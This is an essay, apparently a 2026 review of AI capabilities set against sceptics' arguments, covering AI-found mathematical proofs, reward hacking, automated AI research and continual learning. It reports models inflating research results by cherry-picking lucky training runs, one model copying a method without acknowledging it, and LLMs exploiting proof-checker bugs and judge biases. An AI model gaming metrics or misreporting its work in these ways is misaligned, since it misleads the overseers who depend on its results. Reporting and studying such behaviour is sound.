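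*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the proof. Alpöge had directed the work towards combining two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and then found the right analogous situation for the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a long chain would stand for one repeat of a zero. Claude proposed that the chain be about √X lifts long for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such moments and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

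Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and nobody else can confirm who thought of what, but he does credit both sides with specific steps. The timeline in his letter begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method, so some of the groundwork probably came from another company's model.

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean and no paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions favourably. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized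 Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that another independent checker checked all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

### How much was the model's work

Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. He thought it took extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have managed without him. Alpöge's own account supports the claim about guidance. He chose the ingredients and found the setting where they could work, which may have been the hardest part.

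This explanation fails as a general account of the year's results. In October the model usually had no guidance beyond a single prompt, and Anthropic reports none for its core 3-SAT algorithm. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* compares Claude's part in the Jacobian counterexample to that of a piece of chalk. That comparison was already a stretch in July, and it does not fit a model that can be given a list of 4,000 problems and return a proof.

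There are also reasons not to overstate what the models did. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs, so outsiders have to take its word for the rest. People also chose the problems, and the models had learned from centuries of human mathematics. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised his favourite trick in the solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative.

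Marcus also argues that a hybrid system of the kind he has long recommended achieved the success. He describes Lean as a symbolic AI system and says that Alpöge and Claude relied heavily on it and on Mathlib, which people spent years building. He is right that this was an LLM-based system and not an LLM alone. Lean contains routines, such as omega, that complete small steps without any neural network.

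But the chain of theta lifts didn't come from Lean. Lean can reject a bad step and finish a routine one, but the plan of a proof has to come from a person or a model. Alpöge also said that a written version existed and that he and Claude had "also formalized" the arguments, so at least part of the reasoning seems to have been done in ordinary mathematical language.

The October papers are a better test because more than half of them came without Lean code. If Lean had been essential to finding proofs, many of those papers would probably be wrong, but only a few errors surfaced in the first days. This is weak evidence, because few people had read the papers closely by then and the model may have used Lean while it worked. Even if it did, a proof checker doesn't count as a different architecture, so these successes don't support claim C.

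Marcus also compares the result to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he calls brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models behind these proofs also write prose and software. That range doesn't establish whether their success in mathematics carries over to subjects without a proof checker.

### Counterexamples and general proofs

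In August, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers asked whether LLMs were mainly good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples had settled nearly all of the most famous problems LLMs had solved until then. One of the ten solutions was the first construction of a non-sofic group, a group whose multiplication table cannot be approximated by shuffling finite sets. Another concerned the smallest number of points for which colouring every line between them with one of k colours must produce a triangle of a single colour. That number is 6 for two colours and 17 for three, and OpenAI's model showed that it eventually exceeds cᵏ for every fixed c. Proving this requires showing that large colourings without such a triangle exist.

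Gowers noted that LLMs could already prove difficult general statements. If they could only find counterexamples, the sceptics' view that they search quickly through many candidates would look more plausible. He also pointed out that "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, yet nobody would call it a counterexample. Gowers suggested looking at which object in the statement a mathematician has to think about.

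The later results make the idea look much weaker. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 October problems, or 21%, as counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most often and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The Riemann hypothesis is about every zero in the strip, so no single example could have proved it.

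Constructions are still common among the most famous results, including the Navier–Stokes singularity and the algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the October release also includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for any given polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had tried to settle this by defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition, although it depends on two other new results from the same release.

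djbinder also counted how many of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved. The total was 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, and the most-discussed problems aren't always the hardest. Neither point comes close to explaining a jump of that size.

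### Proofs that nobody can read

Many mathematicians dislike these results even when they accept them as correct. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics, argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that standard, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. They can define "proof" that way, but the hypothesis is true either way, and mathematicians can now rely on it.

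In early September, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) had raised a more practical worry, that an answer written mostly by AI might spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Much of the problem's value lay in the progress that working on it would bring. Settling it would change little in weather forecasting or engineering, where people already know how well their simulations work.

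How far that happens depends on what people do after the computer has finished. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the three results that Alpöge and his colleagues announced on 20 November by how "digested" they are. He puts a proof about the Euler equations for frictionless fluids first and the Riemann proof last. The Euler proof has both a readable paper and a Lean version.

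That proof has already become much shorter. Alpöge first claimed that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and Marcus repeated the figure as a sign of inelegance. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the number a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. The second draft has 265 pages and still leaves thirteen intermediate statements unproved.

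Claim A says that LLMs cannot produce anything new. Its broad form was already false for LLM-based systems, and results from a single prompt make it harder to defend by crediting a human collaborator. Understanding matters only for the narrower form, which concerns concepts that people can adopt and build on. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, the proof contains something of the sort, and the link between Stepanov's repeated zeros and chains of theta lifts is the obvious candidate.

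Two days after the announcement, Marcus objected that the proof had yielded no new concepts, but it was too early to tell. There has been slightly more time to judge the October result on the zeta function. Its proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Four other papers in the same release cite the result, and according to Leech and colleagues, it has already led to follow-up work elsewhere.

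## Tasks without an exact test

The strongest sceptical argument consistent with the proofs of 2026 is that LLMs improve fastest where an evaluator can judge answers easily and exactly, because laboratories can then train on the results and search for better answers. Most valuable work has no such evaluator. For example, nobody can write a program that accepts good marketing plans and rejects bad ones. Sceptics therefore expect the largest gains to stay in mathematics and programming.

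This supports claim C (that LLMs cannot reach human-level general ability without a different architecture) only indirectly. The argument is about the feedback a system learns from, and a system with a different architecture would also need feedback on whether its plans were good. But people learn to plan and manage from slow, vague feedback. If LLM-based systems can't, they lack something that human-level ability requires.

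### Kruer's case

Jay Kruer gave one of the fullest versions of the argument in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (September 2026). Kruer accepts that laboratories can teach a model almost any specific task with clearly defined levels of success, but argues that a small change to the task can lead to failure or to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what people wanted.

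Kruer thinks only a rigorous specification can prevent reward hacking. He thinks its author must both know the field and be good at writing specifications. Even many skilled software engineers are bad at that, so few people in most fields qualify. The work is also labour-intensive. By Kruer's account, a typical processor project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. At that ratio, a model that did all the design work would save only a quarter of the labour. People also often discover what they want while building it, so they have to keep revising the specification.

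On this view, the Navier–Stokes problem was the easiest possible case, because mathematicians had checked its statement for decades and Lean's developers had designed the software to resist false proofs. Even so, bugs in Lean have let LLMs get false proofs accepted.

Without a specification, people usually rely on human review, but reviewers can't keep up with the amount of text and code that models produce, and they can be fooled. One of Kruer's examples is the backdoor that an attacker hid in xz, a widely used compression tool. Kruer therefore expects full autonomy only where failure has minor consequences, where tasks are narrow and have clear guardrails, or where companies already pay for exhaustive checking, as chip designers do. Elsewhere, LLMs would still need supervision, as a talented intern does.

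Specifying a task formally can take a lot of work, as the mathematicians who spent months building evaluators for AlphaEvolve found. But Kruer asks more of LLMs than employers ask of people. Companies give their accountants rough instructions instead of a formal specification, check some of their work and tolerate occasional mistakes. The comparison doesn't hold for reward hacking, because training against an imperfect checker rewards the errors that the checker misses, whereas nothing selects an accountant's mistakes for being hard to notice.

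### Scoring work that has no right answer

Laboratories have three main ways to score work that no program can verify. A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, such as whether a report gives its sources or considers the main objection. A model judge is an LLM that scores an answer, often against a rubric, or picks the better of two. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

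P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

matches the choices people made. If A scores one point more than B, the model expects people to prefer A 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, it expects 88%. Developers can use any of these scores to choose among sampled answers, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

A rubric covers only what its author thought of, so a report can meet every criterion and still make no sense as a whole. Model judges have biases that other models can exploit. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It also found that model judges tended to favour longer answers and that their choice could depend on which answer came first. A judge may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it is judging.

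Reward models fail in a similar way when a system optimises too hard against them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a more reliable measure of quality first rose and then fell as they pushed the learned reward higher.

Suppose, for example, that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that earns top marks from the judge. Someone who keeps the highest-scoring of ten answers will get a worthless one about 1% of the time. With 5,000 answers, that happens more than 99% of the time. More sampling can therefore ruin the result if the judge has a flaw, though it never hurts if the judge is perfect.

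### Where discovery has sped up

If exact tests that are easy to run were enough, discovery should have accelerated wherever they exist. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for such a pattern by checking public records of discoveries in many fields for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered the records, and METR's researchers audited them.

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. The table converts the 2026 counts to a yearly rate. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library.

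| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The last column doesn't reliably show how much AI contributed. Some people may not mention that they used it, and most of the marks for cURL show only that the finder worked for an AI security company. METR also suggests that people may have spent more on older methods because they feared attackers equipped with AI.

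The counts probably overstate the practical change. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws marked as AI finds were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. According to a security company, the number of known vulnerabilities grew 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited grew only 10%. The 10% figure may still rise, since attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

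Security fits the sceptics' argument well, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Anthropic reported that engineers with no security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

METR was more cautious about mathematics. By its count, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server had also risen from 377 in January to 743 in July, though a count of papers doesn't measure discovery. The autumn's results have settled the matter. The Riemann hypothesis alone appears on three of the lists METR used.

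Surprisingly, METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven optimisation problems it followed, all of which have precise scores and long records. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with only one small change. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, five AI contributions account for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system cut the record in a similar contest for image recognition by about 23%, but improvements of that size are not unusual in the contest's history.

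An exact test is therefore not enough by itself. METR offers four possible reasons for the difference between fields:

- People may have spent far more on using LLMs to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for that work.
- Some fields may be harder for LLMs, or laboratories may have trained models less for them.
- Companies may keep their discoveries secret, especially those that make AI training more efficient.
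- Poor records may hide an acceleration.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. In the speedrun, the deep improvements came from people. One was Muon, a training method that came from original research in October 2024 and cut the time by 21%. When TTT-Discover beat the best human entries on a chip program, the experts who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". If AI mostly makes shallow improvements, it will speed up a field only until those run out.

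OpenAI's October proof has since broken one of METR's seven records. It lowered the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent by 0.121, about 50 times as much as the six improvements between 2010 and 2024 combined. Because the model did this by proving a theorem, the result is better evidence of progress in mathematics than of an ability to speed up chess programs or solvers.

### Automating AI research

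AI research has many exact tests, such as whether code runs and how well a trained model scores, but researchers also have to decide what to try and what a result means. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far its own agents have got. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
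|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that better agents may not explain the whole rise, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The rise could overstate the agents' improvement, or understate it if people who trust an agent more give it harder work.

Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering. The difficulty of a task seems to matter at least as much as how easy it is to check. Agents did worse on serving code even though engineers can measure whether it gives the right output and how fast it runs, while spotting trouble in a training run takes some judgement.

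The agents are valuable even when they fail half the time. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. That choice was hypothetical, but the median researcher actually used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up 62% in a month.

Doing a whole research project is much harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and asked them to invent a better method of post-training. They compared the results with a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and when the methods were compared over equal time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable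 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This raises the reported score on any noisy test. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Anyone who wanted to use the models' research would have had to check all of it.

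The models had scores to work towards, so the lack of a test can't explain this failure. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training and still fell short of it, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial copy that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Still, Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they think recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

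Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research without a numerical target. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such tests are needed because existing benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. However, the study covered only two cases, and authors may prefer work that resembles their own.

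Agents can greatly speed up research without being able to do it alone. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no clear bottleneck ahead.

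That is compatible with the failures above. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. It could not go any faster until agents took over some of the remaining half, much of which is judgement.

### Judging research

Agents can already beat experienced researchers when someone else has chosen the goal and the measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery of the user. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

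Models do much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, and compared their choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and people get an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing.

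Newer models have not improved on that. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test with three of them and found that two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. This is a problem for training research judgement with a model judge, because a judge that is right 60% of the time would reward the worse proposal in two pairs out of five.

METR's November tests gave similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks depend on the opinions of a small group of specialists, and people's 77% on *TASTE* suggests that specialists often disagree. But disagreement alone should not have kept the models from coming close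 to the human figure.

### Tests that are slow or noisy

Many tasks fall between proof checking and expert opinion because their results can be tested in the real world, but only later. For example, someone designing a protein to attach to a chosen target has to wait for a laboratory to make the protein and test it.

In November, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins, a task that usually requires specialised biology models. Designs from GPT-6.2 showed signs of binding to all five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News (November 2026).

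A laboratory can test many designs at once. If each has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds. A slow test is therefore much less of an obstacle when people can run it in parallel and trust the result. But binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, and the later tests on people take years.

Forecasts can be scored only after the outcome is known, and the scores are noisy. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to events that really have a 60% chance. Under a common scoring rule, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, it would take nearly 400 questions to reliably distinguish this forecaster from one who says 60%. Because there is so little to learn from a single outcome, forecasting should be hard for LLMs by the sceptics' argument.

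Professional forecasters were better than AI systems at predicting events until recently. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that. In September, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won it (AFP, October 2026).

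Progress in forecasting is the strongest evidence against the claim that progress depends on easy, exact tests. Forecasting requires people to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, and no program can check at the time whether they did it well. Sceptics could correctly reply that developers can train and test models on thousands of old questions whose answers are now known. But companies also keep records of past decisions and how they turned out, which suggests a way to make progress in other fields with slow feedback.

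### Ordinary professional work

Epoch AI has tried to measure how well models do ordinary work by giving them some of its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They graded the results with a rubric based on the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

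A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be worth much less than two-thirds of a finished one, because somebody has to find out what is missing. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index in November still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is a small research organisation, so its tasks may not represent office work generally, but they involve gathering context and using several tools, which most benchmarks leave out.

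Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, he called it "almost" AGI. He uses AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His first example was a video the model made from one loosely worded request. He thought the video approached an expert's work and showed judgement and creativity. He still found important areas where the model fell well behind people, though simple errors no longer explained why.

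Mollick and Epoch's researchers may both be right. A request for something impressive has many good answers, while an employer needs a particular article that is accurate and finished. Creative work with no exact test can even be easier for a model than routine work with many requirements.

### How fast the gap is closing

Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it had measured might not extend to tasks that are hard to verify. The evidence since then is uneven, and the fields differ mainly in whether the right answer eventually becomes known.

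The gap has closed fastest in forecasting, where AI systems made up nearly 20 points in about a year. In AI research, OpenAI's figures imply that the odds of an agent completing a task of two to eight hours roughly tripled between March and October. Another seven months at that rate would raise the share of two-to-four-hour tasks completed from 46% to about 70%. But these tasks include plenty of coding with good tests, and an employer needs more than 70% reliability. By Naam's figures, the 80% time horizon on the companies' own work is only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. He also found that OpenAI's time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had implied.

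AI is probably getting better at ordinary professional work too. When one of Epoch's researchers tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Eight months later, the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements on a broader set of tasks. The two tests used different tasks and grading, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how fast AI is improving.

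The gap in research judgement shows no sign of closing yet. The newer models did no better on *TASTE* than the older ones, though a small improvement could easily go undetected with only three months and 92 pairs. The sceptics' case is now strongest here. It takes years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and nobody ever finds out how the rejected ones would have gone.

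## Learning new things after training

People develop research judgement by working for years and seeing how their choices turn out. An LLM's weights stay fixed once its developers release it, so it loses what it learns while working unless something outside the weights stores it. Richard Sutton takes this as a sign that LLMs are the wrong starting point, while others expect to solve the problem by adding to LLMs.

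### Why Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong start

Sutton told Patel that LLMs learn from records of what people did, when they should learn from the results of their own actions. In his view, a system makes a real prediction only if it changes when the prediction turns out to be wrong. An LLM can give a plausible answer about how a user will reply, but its weights don't change when the user says something else.

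He also denies that predicting text is a goal, because the predictions have no effect on the text. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so the model can't test what it has learned. He therefore rejects the idea that imitation gives a model prior knowledge to build on.

In reinforcement learning, an agent can test its beliefs constantly, even if its goal is far away. It keeps an estimate V of how well things are going, and after each action it calculates

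δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation),

where r is any immediate reward. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 60%. There is no reward yet, so δ is 0.10, and the program at once becomes more likely to make such captures. Sutton thinks the same process could carry an agent through a ten-year project such as building a company.

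He adds that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by getting to know particular clients and colleagues, and no training set covers them.

Sutton's argument about goals describes pre-training well but fits RLVR poorly. A model that gets no reward because its program failed the tests is learning from a consequence of what it did. Imitation also makes that training possible by giving the model some early successes to reinforce. Patel made a similar point about people, arguing that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so young people copy their elders and then make small changes. Sutton agreed, but considers such copying a small addition to trial and error. His point that an LLM's weights stop changing when people start using it still applies in full.

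### The saxophone problem

A few months earlier, Patel (2025) had described the problem this causes for an employer. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to do simple language work for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts, and rated them five out of ten. The main problem was that they didn't improve with practice. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. A beginner couldn't play well just from reading the notes, however good they were.

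Models did improve within a session. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions were good, but it lost its grasp of his style when the session ended. He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that other problems usually limit models first, such as getting confused or being bad at working as agents. He thought that a modest amount of further training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had made this easy to do.

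*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces a later version of Patel's argument, which he framed as a dilemma. Laboratories were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI was not close if they wouldn't. The first claim is too strong, because it is cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have each copy of a model learn it separately.

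### Where a system can store what it learns

| Method | What it stores | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in context | The session so far, in the model's input | The input has limited room, and a new session starts empty |
| Notes and retrieval | Text or programs in files | The system may save the wrong thing, fail to find the right note or trust an outdated one |
| Periodic retraining | Changes to the weights, from collected records of work | Lessons arrive late, and training needs many examples |
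| Weight updates during use | Changes to the weights after each task or batch of tasks | New learning can damage old abilities |

When a session gets too long for the model's input, the software can replace the older text with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had helped it make, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

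Periodic retraining doesn't require a new kind of model. In another reply to Patel, someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, expected developers to add a round of training every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. The same writer expected a more elegant method to follow later.

More frequent updates run into catastrophic forgetting, where training on something new damages what a network could already do. Let g_new and g_old be the gradients for a new task and an old one, meaning the directions in which changing the weights would raise each task's loss fastest. A training step of size η changes the weights by −η g_new, so the loss on the old task changes by roughly

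−η (g_new · g_old).

A training step on the new task also lowers the loss on the old task if the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they conflict, meaning their dot product is negative. The training program doesn't measure the loss on the old task, so it can repeat the damage thousands of times.

To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old examples into the new training, or leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, but that forgetting is still severe over a long sequence of tasks. The paper also points out a privacy risk, since what a system learns from one user could reach another.

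### How much agents have learned in tests

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives agents sequences of related problems from six fields. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

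To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (highest possible score − score without).

A system that scores 40% without memory and 55% with it has a gain of 25%. The best result was a gain of 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its input. Special memory software didn't improve on this simple method. With GPT-5.4, keeping the history gave a gain of 20.1%. One memory system, Mem0, did about as well, while another, ACE, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Agents often repeated early mistakes even after feedback showed that they were wrong.

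These models date from the first half of 2026, but tests from the autumn also found modest learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) used professional assignments with five levels, with later levels building on earlier ones. Across 17 combinations of model and software, feedback and revision raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system finished all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. In one part of *AhaBench* (2026), agents ran a simulated business for a year. One model ended $495 ahead but averaged −$10 over the year because it recovered late.

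Lenton and colleagues compared written notes with weight updates directly. They gave their system 25 kinds of puzzle over 200 rounds, and each kind came back several times with a new example. The system received one penalty point for each wrong answer or request for a demonstration, and 16 for failing a puzzle. Afterwards, the researchers froze the system and tested it on puzzles of the same kinds and on 100 new kinds. The table gives the share of penalty points that each method avoided for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, compared with the same method when the researchers wiped its memory before every puzzle.

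| What the system kept | Saved on familiar kinds | Saved on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The demonstrations it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each kind | 65% | 3% |
| Updated weights | 57% | 29% |

Much of the trouble with notes came from the surrounding software. A stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the software showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before the puzzle was known. As a result, the model saw the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a kind of puzzle came back. When the researchers told it to write, test and store a program for each kind, its saving on familiar puzzles rose from 25% to 74%. But neither notes nor programs measurably helped with new kinds of puzzle, even for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna.

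Updating the weights did help with new kinds of puzzles, but the small model, Qwen, learned by imitating GLM, which is the sort of learning Sutton objects to. Attempts to train Qwen without a stronger teacher failed. Some of the gain came from learning to use the software, which had initially made Qwen worse. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the software and 31 with a simple prompt. Afterwards it solved about 50 with the software, well above the 31 it had solved without it, so it had also learned something about the puzzles themselves.

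### Learning from a few examples

François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the missing output of another grid. Here is a made-up example that is easier than most, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
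0 3 0     0 0 0     5 0 0     0 0 0     0 0 7     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     0 0 2  →  0 0 0     4 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0     0 0 0     5 0 2     0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the last row of the answer is 4 0 7. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30. Every puzzle has a different rule, and a solver needs only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

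Chollet expected LLMs to fail because he thought they could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, which doesn't help with a new rule. For years the results were consistent with his prediction. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, he said that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private version of the test, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

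In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It made six attempts at each puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. Chollet called the result a surprising step in the ability to adapt to new tasks, although OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

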